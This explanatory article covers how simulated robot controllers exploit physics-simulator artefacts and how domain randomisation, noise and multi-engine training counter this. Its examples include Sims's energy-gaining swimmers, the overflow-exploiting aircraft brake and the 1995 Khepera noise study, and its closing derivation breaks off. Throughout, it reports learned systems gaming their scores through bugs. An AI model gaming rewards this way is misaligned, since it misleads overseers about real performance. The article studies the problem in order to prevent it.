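# Randomising simulators so that learned controllers cannot exploit their artefacts

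## How a learner exploits a simulator, and what randomising it changes

Engineers often train robot controllers in simulation, because real robots are slow, costly and breakable, while a computer can run thousands of simulated ones in parallel. A controller, or policy, is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Training runs the policy through many episodes, or trials, each of which is one run of the simulation from a starting state to its end. It scores each episode and changes the policy to raise the score. Some teams do this by evolution, which copies and mutates the best policies of each generation, and others by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy towards the actions that earned reward. The learner is the policy together with its training process.

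Simulated physics is simplified and in places wrong. A simulator artefact is a feature of the simulation that the real system lacks, such as a numerical error or perfectly repeatable motion. If an artefact raises the score, training tends to settle on a behaviour that scores well only because of it. Such a behaviour is called an exploit, and it fails on a real robot.

Engineers say a policy trained in simulation transfers when it succeeds on the real system, and they call any loss of performance in the move the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the reality gap as the mismatch between the two environments and calls the loss of score the "performance gap". The distinction is useful because nobody can remove the mismatch entirely, but a policy may still transfer if it is robust to what remains.

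Domain randomisation aims for that robustness by drawing the simulator's physical or visual parameters at random, usually afresh for each episode. Designers often combine it with random perturbations during an episode, such as pushes, random forces or sensor noise.

### What a simulator computes, and where it goes wrong

A physics simulator divides time into short steps and repeats one calculation at each of them. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the technical documentation of a physics engine common in reinforcement-learning research, sets out the order. From the joint angles the program works out where every body is, and then which bodies touch. It adds up the forces from gravity, motors, springs and contacts, and from these and the bodies' inertia it gets the acceleration. Then it moves everything forward by one step, in the simplest standard scheme like this:

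$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

Here $q$ is position, $v$ velocity, $a$ acceleration and $h$ the length of the step. The formula treats acceleration as constant during each step, which is nearly accurate for slow motion but very inaccurate for fast motion. Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computing time. The choice of formula can also greatly change the result. MuJoCo includes an example pendulum mechanism whose simulation diverges under two of the engine's update schemes, loses energy under a third and conserves it well under a fourth.

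Contact is harder still to simulate. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out three principles that govern it between rigid objects. The ground can push on a foot but never pull it. Friction can reach at most a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together. When a foot slides, friction opposes the motion and removes as much energy as that limit allows. The first two principles don't give the force as a function of the motion. A foot at rest on the floor may carry any load from zero upwards without changing position, so the program can't work out the force from the foot's motion alone. Programmers get round this by softening the laws, for instance by letting bodies overlap slightly and pushing them apart as a spring would. Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt the main contact solvers in common code, compared them, and concluded that some widely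 used approximations "can severely widen the reality gap".

MuJoCo's designers defend its soft contact because real materials also give a little, which seems fair. Still, an object in MuJoCo can start to slide only if it also moves slightly at right angles to the surface. For collisions, the engine replaces a hollow mesh with the smallest convex shape that encloses it, so it treats a cup as solid unless the user builds the cup from several pieces.

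The simulator's model also leaves some things out and gets others slightly wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues list robot links that bend, batteries whose voltage sags under load, and friction and mass values that are hard to measure and drift as parts wear. Better measurement can reduce these errors but not eliminate them, because a simulator with perfectly measured parameters would still be an approximation.

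### Why a search for high scores finds the errors

A learner can exploit a simulator without any intent to cheat. A policy's simulated score is its real performance plus the simulator's error, and training optimises only the sum. Suppose 10,000 candidate policies would all do equally well on the real robot, and the simulator misjudges each by a random error of about one point, as often too low as too high. The simulator is right on average, but it will overrate the top-scoring policy by nearly four points.

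*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the effect a name, simulation optimisation bias, and derives it for randomised simulators from a standard inequality. Write $\hat J_n(\theta)$ for the average score, over $n$ sampled simulators, of a policy whose adjustable numbers are $\theta$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_n(\theta)\big]$$

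If one picks the best policy for each sample and averages those best scores, the result is at least as high as the highest expected score of any single policy. A policy's training score therefore overstates how good the policy is, even when the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased.

Real artefacts are easier to exploit than random errors because similar policies share them. A policy that gains a little from an artefact usually has close variants that gain more, so training can strengthen the exploit step by step. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected cases in which evolution amplified minor flaws in simulated physics this way, including creatures that drew free energy from integration errors. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, call models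 trained with reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to breaking the constraints that developers impose.

The fluid model used to simulate a robotic fish in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) has no memory, so it cannot distinguish a large, slow tail stroke from a small, fast flutter. With no limit on its commands, the policy converged on the flutter. The model's coefficients had not been fitted to that kind of motion, and the motor does not reproduce it. The paper suggests as a general rule that whatever a model cannot penalise is free reward, but acknowledges that its experiments don't prove this, because the team never ran the unconstrained policy on the fish. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement-learning research, reports that in early experiments a behaviour earned high reward in simulation but the physical robot could not reproduce it.

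### The objective once the simulator varies

Without randomisation, training maximises the score in a single simulator. With it, training maximises an average over many. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write this objective as a nested expectation. With the disturbances at each step spelled out separately, it reads:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\;\mathbb{E}_{w_0,\dots,w_{T-1}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

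At the start of an episode, the program draws the physical parameters $\xi$ (masses, friction coefficients, motor delays) and the initial state $s_0$. At each of the $T$ steps, it draws a disturbance $w_t$, such as a push or a sensor error. One sampled set of these random values is called a draw. The reward $r$ depends on the state $s_t$ and the motor command $a_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is one or just below it, and when it is below one, later rewards count slightly less.

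Randomising the simulator discourages exploits that work in only a few versions, because the learner is trained to maximise its average score across all of them. An exploit that scores 100 in one simulator and nothing in nineteen others averages 5, far below a policy that scores 60 in all twenty. An exploit that works equally well in every version still averages 100, so randomising does not discourage it.

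Varying the starting state makes it harder for a policy to succeed by memorising a movement. If every episode begins in the same pose and the physics is deterministic, an open-loop policy, which plays a fixed sequence of commands and ignores its sensors, can score as well as any other. MuJoCo reproduces the same motion from a saved start and command sequence on the same version and machine, but no real robot does. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) found that standard benchmark tasks produced "trajectory-centric policies", tied to one path of motion, and that more diverse starting states produced policies able to recover from large disturbances. More diverse starts also slow learning. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports both the benefit and the slower learning for simulated walking tasks, whose default starts are nearly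 identical across episodes.

Randomising physical parameters has a different effect, because each parameter keeps one hidden value for a whole episode. A gait that depends on one exact friction coefficient now fails in most episodes. The learner does better with a gait that tolerates the whole range or, if the policy has memory, one that infers the friction from how the feet slip and adapts. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions on the family of simulators, the best policy with memory for the randomised family performs nearly as well on the real system as the best policy for that system, in the sense that the total gap between them grows more slowly than the length of the episode. But the proof assumes that the real system belongs to the family.

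One practical reason to draw these parameters once per episode is that changing them at every step can make objects move for no physical reason. Muratore and colleagues give the example of a stack of cubes whose sizes change at every step while their positions stay fixed. The cubes would overlap or lose contact, and the stack would move. Drawing once per episode is the usual practice, they add, but it has no rigorous theoretical justification.

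Forces and noise raise no such problem, so a program can draw new values for them at every step. They make an episode unpredictable even from a known start, so a fixed sequence of commands drifts steadily away from the intended motion. A feedback policy, whose commands depend on what it senses, can correct the drift. Sensor noise also lowers the score of any behaviour that needs implausibly exact readings. The noise must be large enough to have a useful effect but small enough that the policy can still learn.

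Randomising the strength of the effects in a simulator does not correct for effects that it lacks. For the fish, a designer could draw new fluid coefficients for every episode, but each resulting fluid would still have no memory, so a fast flutter could keep earning reward in all of them.

### A pole balanced upright

The simplest case to work through by hand is a weight on top of a light rod 1 m long, with a hinge at the base and a motor that can push it either way. If $\theta$ is the lean from the vertical, gravity accelerates the lean at $9.81\sin\theta$, which is zero when the rod is exactly upright. If the rod starts there at rest, a noiseless simulator adds nothing to its velocity or position at any step, so the rod stays upright indefinitely and a policy that does nothing gets a perfect score.

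No real pole stands at exactly zero. For a small initial lean $\theta_0$, with the pole at rest, the lean grows as

$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cosh(3.13\,t)$$

where 3.13 is the square root of 9.81. An error of 0.001 radians puts the tip one millimetre off centre. After two seconds the factor $\cosh(3.13\times 2)$ is about 260, and the lean is about 15 degrees. So a very small random bump is enough to remove the do-nothing solution. Designers of benchmarks build this in. Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, a standard test task with a pole on a cart, perturbs the starting position and velocity at random on a scale of 0.01 by default, and ends the episode when the pole leans more than 0.2 radians. From a lean of 0.01 the one-metre pole would pass that limit in about 1.2 seconds.

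How the bump varies matters a good deal. Suppose the pole starts upright and one bump per episode sets it moving at 0.00313 radians per second, which leads to almost the same fall as a lean of 0.001 radians. If the bump always comes from the left at the same moment, a policy can store an equal push from the right and apply it at that moment without using a sensor. The table gives the average number of seconds, out of the ten after the bump, before the lean passes 0.2 radians. It assumes that the feedback policy's sensor and motor are good enough to balance the pole.

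| Bump | Do nothing | Memorised counter-push | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Same side, same strength | 1.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Random side, same strength | 1.9 | 5.8 | 10 |
| Random side, strength anywhere from zero to the same maximum | 2.2 | 2.0 | 10 |

If the bump is identical in every episode, training does not favour balancing over replaying a memorised push. Choosing left or right with equal probability helps less than one might expect, because the memorised push still cancels the bump in half the episodes and so does far better than doing nothing. The push loses its value only when the bump's strength varies as well. An almost perfect match is then of little use, since each tenfold cut in the leftover error adds only about 0.7 seconds of standing time. Standing for the full ten seconds would require the push to match the bump to roughly one part in a hundred billion.

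### What to ask of a randomised simulator

The pole example suggests three questions for any case: what does the designer vary, when does the program redraw it, and what can the learner know about the draw? A feedback policy that senses the pole leaning gets information about the bump, but only after the bump and through its sensors, as it would on a real robot. The learner can exploit regularities that repeat across episodes because training can store them in the policy in advance.

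Such regularities are easy to create by accident, and people sometimes create them on purpose. A computer generates random numbers with a deterministic procedure, so a program that always starts the procedure from the same number, called the seed, repeats the same draws. Muratore and colleagues credit Ng and Jordan (2000) with proposing to control a simulator's random numbers so that different policies face identical conditions. This makes comparisons between policies fairer, but it also makes the simulator deterministic again, and a learner that meets only a few fixed draws may fit each one individually. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that policies generalised better after training on more seeds.

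Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment on learning in evolved neural networks in which randomising one feature of the simulation left another open to exploitation. Simulated agents met a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous, and had to learn which was which from reward and punishment. The researchers redrew the edibility of each object every generation so that networks could not evolve with the answers built in. High-scoring networks still evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always strictly alternated, so a network only had to reverse its last reward. The researchers then randomised the order as well, which solved the problem.

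## Virtual creatures that used errors in simulated physics

Randomising the order of food and poison worked because a new order could break the pattern. Errors in simulated physics are often harder to remove by randomising. From the 1990s onwards, researchers who evolved virtual creatures encountered several such errors. Where a fix is recorded, they repaired the simulator or changed the scoring instead of adding randomness.

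### Swimmers, jumpers and falling towers

Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved creatures made of rigid blocks connected by joints, with a small neural network that set the force at each joint. A typical population held 300 creatures, and the best-scoring fifth survived each generation. The bodies evolved as well as the networks, so a creature could develop whatever shape best exploited an error in the physics. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the results on video, with outtakes of unexpected cheating.

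To simulate swimming, Sims switched off gravity, added drag and scored each creature by its speed. Lehman and colleagues recount that his simulator at first used the simple Euler method, which is similar to the update formula in the previous section, and that its errors built up when parts moved fast. Creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims patched the flaw. His finished system used a Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the acceleration at several points within each step and adjusts the length of the step to its estimated error.

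The jumpers used a bug in the collision code. When a creature struck the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the program applied a force that threw it into the air. Sims fixed this bug too, though Lehman and colleagues don't describe the change. The finished system shortened the time step whenever bodies would otherwise overlap by more than a set tolerance.

Sims scored land creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like crawling, but tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. The simulated fall was realistic, since a real tower also picks up speed as it falls, but the score rewarded energy the creature had at the start. Sims fixed this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then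 scoring the creature. Random starting poses or pushes would have been a poor substitute, because a tall body falls whichever way it leans.

Changing a score can also open a new loophole. Lehman and colleagues describe later work by Peter Krcah, who evolved creatures to raise their centre of gravity as high as possible and sometimes got a tall tower that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air and scored almost ten times as well as earlier jumps.

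### Soft robots and an aircraft brake

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, built soft robots from small cubic cells of up to four materials. Two of the materials swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle, and the other two were passive, one soft and one stiff. By default a robot could fill a grid of ten by ten by ten cells. Its score was the distance its centre of mass moved during ten muscle cycles.

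To save computing time, the simulator based its time step on the number of cells in the body. It treated larger bodies as less stable and gave them shorter steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution reduced some robots to a few cells, which gave them a long step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the floor between steps, before the program detected any contact. The collision code pushed the cells out with an upward force, and the robots moved quickly across the floor by vibrating.

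A cell moving down at one metre per second sinks at most 1 mm into the ground during a one-millisecond time step, but up to 1 cm during a ten-millisecond one. If the contact force acts like a spring, a cell that sinks ten times as deep is pushed back ten times as hard. Because body size set the time step, evolution could select for a larger numerical error. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the time-step rule so that cells sank less deeply.

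In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Robert Feldt (1998) describes evolving control programs for a brake that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable, and after every ten metres of cable the program sets the brake pressure for the next ten. The simulated aircraft weighed 4 to 25 tonnes and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. A program incurred penalties if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, or if the force on the cable, the aircraft's hook or the pilot exceeded its limit. During evolution, each program had to stop 25 different aircraft.

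Feldt expected the problem to take many generations. Lehman and colleagues recount that near-perfect programs appeared almost at once, which made him suspect the simulator. He found that the calculation of the force on the hook could overflow, so that a number too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero. A program that braked with enormous force could therefore get a perfect score for gentleness.

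Lehman and colleagues do not report how Feldt repaired the calculation. A simple repair would be to end the episode as a failure as soon as the force exceeds a physical limit, long before the number overflows. In the 1998 paper, Feldt calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" because it scores every program. The 80 programs in that paper succeeded on an average of 87% of 10,000 test aircraft, and the best program succeeded on 96%. These results suggest that the scores no longer depended on the overflow.

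### Fragile and systematic exploits

Randomisation would probably have stopped only some of these behaviours. It disrupts fragile exploits, which need a precise coincidence, such as two corners that meet at one exact angle or, in a case from the next section, a robot that turns by exactly ninety degrees. It would not stop a systematic exploit, which works in every randomised version of the simulator.

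Sims's jumpers look fragile, because the corners had to touch in a certain way. Suppose the error occurs only when a joint angle falls within a window 0.1 degrees wide, and noise spreads the angle evenly over 10 degrees. A creature that used to trigger the error every time would then trigger it in one attempt in a hundred.

Even noise that cuts an exploit's success rate to 1% per collision may not be enough. If the score is the greatest height reached during the test, the creature needs only one success, and a creature that knocks its corners together a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one. Rare successes can also raise the average score across tests. If an ordinary jump reaches one metre and the error throws the creature a thousand metres up, an exploit that works in 1% of tests still averages ten metres. Noise works better against a fragile exploit when the score has an upper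 limit, or when it measures the average height during the test rather than the peak.

The error that the vibrating soft robots exploited looks systematic, because a long time step lets a small body sink into the floor whatever its exact weight or the floor's friction. Feldt's overflow also survived a good deal of variation, since the early programs scored nearly perfectly even with heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues give another example from NERO, a video game whose players trained evolving robots by building obstacle courses. The robots were supposed to walk around walls, but they consistently evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game's engine and let them climb straight up. Moving the walls would not have helped, because the wiggle worked wherever a wall stood, so the developers had to remove the bug.

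Agents trained by reinforcement learning exploit such errors too. Muratore and colleagues cite agents trained by Baker and colleagues (2020) that gained an unexpected advantage by exploiting the physics engine. A recent systematic case is the simulated fish of 2026, whose fast tail flutter worked well because the fluid model was memoryless. In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) suggest that the problem is general. They hypothesise that efficiency in simulation conflicts with transfer, because the most efficient simulated solutions often rely on badly modelled phenomena.

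### A spring that gains energy in every draw

A single spring is enough to prove that systematic exploits exist. Take a mass $m$ on a frictionless spring of stiffness $k$. It oscillates at a frequency of $\omega=\sqrt{k/m}$ radians per second, and its total energy should never change. The explicit Euler method moves it forward by a step of length $h$ like this:

$$x_{t+h}=x_t+h\,v_t,\qquad v_{t+h}=v_t-h\,\omega^2x_t$$

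Both updates use only the old position $x_t$ and the old velocity $v_t$. The formula in the previous section differs in one symbol, because it uses the new velocity to update the position. The energy is

$$E_t=\tfrac12 m\left(v_t^2+\omega^2x_t^2\right)$$

To get the energy after the step, square the two updates:

$$v_{t+h}^2=v_t^2-2h\omega^2x_tv_t+h^2\omega^4x_t^2$$

$$\omega^2x_{t+h}^2=\omega^2x_t^2+2h\omega^2x_tv_t+h^2\omega^2v_t^2$$

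The middle terms cancel when the two lines are added, which leaves

$$E_{t+h}=\left(1+\omega^2h^2\right)E_t$$

The factor is greater than one for every spring and every time step. At 20 radians per second (about three oscillations a second) and a step of 0.01 seconds, it is 1.04. After 100 steps, or one simulated second, the spring has about 50 times the energy it started with. A spring that oscillates twice as fast has a factor of 1.16, and its energy grows nearly three-million-fold in the same second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the formula shows why quick twitches would gain much more energy than slow strokes.

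If the program redraws the stiffness in every episode, anywhere from half to one and a half times its normal value, the energy of the softest spring grows about 7-fold in a second and that of the stiffest about 340-fold. Randomising the stiffness or the mass changes how fast the energy grows but never makes it shrink. The average growth over all the draws is about 87-fold, compared with 50-fold for the fixed spring, because the stiff draws add more than the soft ones take away. A learner whose score rises in proportion to the energy would therefore gain more from the exploit with the randomised spring.

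Random pushes don't help either. A push that is equally likely to go left or right adds energy on average, and the next step multiplies that energy along with the energy already in the spring. The spring avoids gaining energy only if it starts exactly at rest, and a random starting state rules that out.

Drag can prevent this energy gain. If drag slows the mass at a rate $c$ per second, the energy changes by a factor of about $1-ch+\omega^2h^2$ per step, averaged over an oscillation. The spring gains energy only if $\omega^2h$ is greater than $c$. At 20 radians per second and a step of 0.01 seconds, the threshold is a drag rate of 4 per second. Randomising the drag above and below that value would make the exploit fail in some episodes. But a learner that can double the frequency raises the threshold to 16 per second, so a range of drag that stops one twitch may not stop a faster one. This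 may also be why extra damping at ground contact was a sensible part of the repair for the soft robots.

### Repairing the simulator

The best fix for the spring is to change the formula so that the program updates the position using the new velocity. The energy then fluctuates slightly but doesn't grow, as long as $\omega h$ stays below 2. Shortening the step helps less. With explicit Euler and a step of 0.001 seconds, the simulation takes ten times the computation, and the spring's energy still grows by 49% in a second.

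A designer can also check for this kind of error directly. In a sound simulation, a creature's energy cannot rise by more than the work done on it by its motors and any outside forces. A program can compare the two and flag episodes where the energy rises by more than that work. This check would probably have caught the twitching swimmers.

Somebody must notice an error in the simulator before it can be repaired, and fixing one may only lead the search to another. In a case that Lehman and colleagues recount, William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Evolution placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, but ended the collaboration when the next results violated another physical law.

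Ready-made physics engines do not solve the problem either. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-creation of Sims's work on ordinary PCs, points out deficiencies in off-the-shelf engines and pitfalls in using them. Engineers who have the real robot can use measurements to correct the simulator, as some legged-robot teams did.

### Testing in a second physics engine

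An exploit that depends on one engine's error will usually fail in an engine that handles the same calculation differently. Testing a finished policy in a second engine can therefore reveal such exploits with little effort, before anyone risks a robot. Muratore and colleagues report that one such test, which moved policies between the Vortex and Bullet engines in both directions, revealed notable differences between the two. They list numerical solvers, friction models and contact models among the usual causes.

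The differences can be large. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies to make a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, imitate 14 reference motions. An attempt failed if the average position error across body parts ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for policies trained in one engine and tested in four.

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
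|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| IsaacSim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100 | 12.1 |

Every policy did well in the physics engine it was trained in, but most did badly in other engines. Even when policies were transferred between IsaacGym and IsaacSim, both made by Nvidia, success fell to 32% in one direction and 14% in the other.

A low score in a second engine suggests that the policy may have used an artefact, but the policy may instead have learned physically realistic movements that are too finely tuned to one model of contact. The test also can't show which engine is closer to the real robot. A high score is evidence only against the use of errors that the engines don't share. For example, if both fluid models ignore the fluid's earlier motion, a fast tail flutter that exploits this will score well in both engines.

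### Training across several engines

The next step is to train in several engines, so that a behaviour has to score well in all of them. In the spring example, a program could randomly choose the update formula as well as the stiffness for each episode. The explicit version of Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1.04 at each step, while the implicit version, which uses the new position and velocity in both updates, divides it by 1.04. The sign of the error would then vary between episodes, which could not happen when only the stiffness varied.

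Whether the exploit survives still depends on how the task is scored. After one second, one formula has multiplied the energy by 50 and the other has removed almost all of it, so the average gain is still about 25-fold. A learner rewarded in proportion to energy would therefore keep the exploit. A task with a limited reward, such as following a reference motion, avoids this because being thrown across the room earns nothing.

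In *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, Boeing and Braunl (2012) ran several physics simulators at once and used the spread between them as the range of variation that an evolved controller had to tolerate before it moved to a real robot. *Bridging the Reality Gap* describes a two-simulator version for the Nao, a small humanoid robot, in which the second simulator was meant to catch behaviours that relied on a weak point of the first. A ball kick evolved this way transferred to the real robot "with reasonable fidelity".

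PolySim brings the idea to reinforcement learning by training one policy in several engines at the same time. HumanoidVerse and RoboVerse let researchers switch a task between engines, but Lei and colleagues say that neither trains a policy in several at once. In PolySim, each engine runs as a separate process, and a layer of software translates between the engines and the learner. PolySim matches masses, friction, motor settings and time steps as closely as the engines allow. Changing the parameters of any single engine cannot reproduce the remaining differences, which are mainly in how each engine solves contacts and moves bodies forward in time.

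Lei and colleagues trained policies in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis together and tested them in MuJoCo, a simulator not used in training. They reported a success rate 52.8 percentage points higher than that of training in IsaacSim alone, 44.3 points higher than Genesis alone and 6.4 points higher than IsaacGym alone. The success rate of the jointly trained policies works out to 56.4% in all three comparisons.

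The smallest of those gains was in MuJoCo, where training in IsaacGym alone already reached 50%, so adding the other two engines helped little. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together reached only 10% there, slightly worse than Genesis alone. Much of the improvement in MuJoCo may therefore come from including IsaacGym rather than from using a variety of engines. Other combinations support the method better. Controllers trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded in 40% of attempts in IsaacGym, where training in either engine alone had not passed 15%. Training in IsaacGym and Genesis together reached 83% in IsaacSim, compared with 32% for IsaacGym alone and 72% for Genesis alone.

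The comparison with ordinary parameter randomisation is weak evidence because it covers only one motion. Policies trained with randomised parameters in either IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo. A policy trained in both engines without randomised parameters also succeeded in 10% of attempts, but followed the motion more closely. The policy trained in all three engines succeeded in every attempt.

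The engines also need to run in parallel, because when the team trained a policy in one engine after another, each new stage tended to erase what the policy had learned in the last. Compared with single-engine training, success on five motions in unfamiliar engines rose by 3.5% in IsaacSim and 4.9% in Genesis but fell in IsaacGym and MuJoCo.

Lei and colleagues describe the extra computation from using three engines as negligible, which is true relative to Genesis, the slowest engine. One round of training took 5.0 seconds with all three and 4.7 seconds with Genesis alone. But it took 2.1 seconds with IsaacGym alone, so switching to three engines would more than double the time per round for a team that now uses only IsaacGym.

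The paper also offers a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller reality gap than any single one. The proof bounds the difference in score between a simulator and the real world by the distance between their probabilities for what happens next. The spring example illustrates this: one formula gains 4% of energy per step, the other loses about 4%, and an even mixture comes very close to the truth. However, the proof assumes that some mixture of the engines is closer to reality than the best single engine, which is false when all the engines err in the same direction. It also treats every time step as a blend of the engines, whereas in training each simulated robot runs in one engine.

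Lei and colleagues trained policies in several physics engines with randomised parameters, then ran them on a real G1 robot. They report that all the policies worked without further training, but support this with videos rather than success rates. They do not compare these policies on the robot with policies trained in a single engine. Their numerical evidence is about transfer from one simulator to another.

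## A wheeled robot trained at three noise levels

The multi-engine tests mostly compared simulators with each other, but an older and much smaller experiment compared simulation with a real robot. For *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey carried out thirty evolutionary runs in a simulator with no noise, realistic noise or twice the realistic amount, then ran the evolved controllers on the robot.

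At the time, many roboticists doubted that simulation was worth the trouble. Rodney Brooks had said that programs which worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones. Husbands and Harvey had replied that a designer could build the simulator from measurements and add noise to it. They suggested adding more noise than the real robot has, in the hope that a controller that could handle the extra noise would also handle the simulator's errors.

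### A simulator built from measurements

The robot was a Khepera, a cylinder 5.8 cm wide and 3 cm high with two driven wheels. Its eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, can either detect nearby objects by reflection or measure the surrounding light.

Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi had already evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera, using a table of sampled sensor readings. Those controllers transferred badly until they had evolved for a few more generations on the real robot. Jakobi and colleagues instead wrote equations for the sensors and wheels, measured the robot, and fitted the constants. To simulate a proximity sensor, the program traced ten rays from it across a half circle and added up their contributions:

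$$I=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\cos\beta_i\left(\frac{a}{d_i^2}+b\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to the nearest object along ray $i$, $\beta_i$ is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor, and the fitted constants are $a=3515.0$ and $b=-91.4$. The program used a more elaborate model for the light from a desk lamp, which it treated as five points with the brightest in the middle. The simulated wheels used an approximation of the robot's speed controller and matched the real wheels best with the same three settings as the real controller. The program updated the simulation every tenth of a second.

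The team also measured the standard deviation, or typical size, of the scatter in the real readings. At the "observed" noise level, the program added random errors with this standard deviation to the sensors and motors. The "double" level used twice that standard deviation, and the "zero" level added no errors.

### Obstacle avoidance and light seeking

In the obstacle-avoidance task, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena with four cardboard cylinders in it. Its score was

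$$F=V\left(1-\sqrt{D}\right)$$

where $V$ is the sum of the wheel speeds over the trial and $D$ is the accumulated difference between the left and right wheels, both scaled to a standard range. Left and right turns cancel in $D$, so the formula penalises a robot that always turns the same way. The team chose it to encourage turning in both directions.

In the light-seeking task, a 60-watt lamp stood at one end of a 110 by 70 cm arena and the robot started near the other end. The score was one divided by the sum of the squared distances to the lamp at each time step, so a robot scored best by approaching quickly and staying close.

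For each task and noise level, the team ran evolution five times with a population of 64 neural networks. Each run consisted of a thousand evaluations, each averaged over two trials of twenty simulated seconds. The robot started each trial facing a random direction, from a random position near the centre of the arena for obstacle avoidance and from a fixed position for light seeking.

### How closely the robot matched the simulation

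The researchers gave each of the thirty controllers two scores out of ten. The behaviour score measured how good and robust the controller's behaviour was in simulation, and the correspondence score measured how closely the real robot behaved like the simulated one. Each row of the table covers five controllers.

| Task | Noise | Average behaviour score | Average correspondence score | Range of correspondence scores |
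|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Zero | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4–8 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Observed | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7–9 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5–8 |
| Light seeking | Zero | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4–8 |
| Light seeking | Observed | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6–10 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2–7 |

Controllers evolved with the observed level of noise scored best on both measures in both tasks. Those evolved without noise usually moved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation, while most of those evolved with double the observed noise moved less erratically or responded less.

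Five controllers per row is a small sample. Randomly shuffling the ten correspondence scores for zero and observed noise between the two groups produces a gap at least as large as the real one about one time in eight for obstacle avoidance and about one in seven for light seeking. For both tasks together, the figure is only about one in 66, which is fairly good evidence that observed noise beat zero noise. But the scores were subjective. The people who gave them had built the simulator, and two of them had argued for adding noise.

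A high correspondence score also doesn't mean that the robot did its task well. The only controller to score ten for correspondence was a light seeker that scored five for behaviour, so the real robot faithfully reproduced a mediocre behaviour. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) switched to the simpler test of whether the real robot does what its controller evolved to do.

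Jakobi and colleagues cautioned that a Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots, and that their method would quickly become less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex. Later experience with legged robots supports this. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) report that every simulator their team tried had reality-gap problems. When they moved the controller that scored best in simulation to a real four-legged robot, its score differed from the simulated one by more than 100%.

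### A loop of exact right angles

One of the obstacle avoiders evolved without noise always turned exactly ninety degrees in the same direction. Four such turns make a full circle, so the simulated robot went round the arena indefinitely and scored well.

The strategy worked in simulation because a noiseless robot always reacts identically to the same situation. The real Khepera never made exactly the same turn twice, so it could not settle into the loop. Its network also ignored obstacles on one side. This did no harm in simulation, where the loop kept that side clear, but the real robot drifted off course and hit things. The researchers gave this controller five for correspondence because the general style of movement was still recognisable.

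The random starts had not prevented any of this. An idealised version shows how a loop can survive them. Suppose a robot in an empty square room drives straight until it reaches a wall, turns exactly ninety degrees left, and turns again if it is still facing the wall. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between its path and the wall it has just left, and let $z_n$ be its position on the $n$-th wall, as a fraction of the wall's length from the corner it has just passed. Then

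$$z_{n+1}=(1-z_n)\tan\alpha$$

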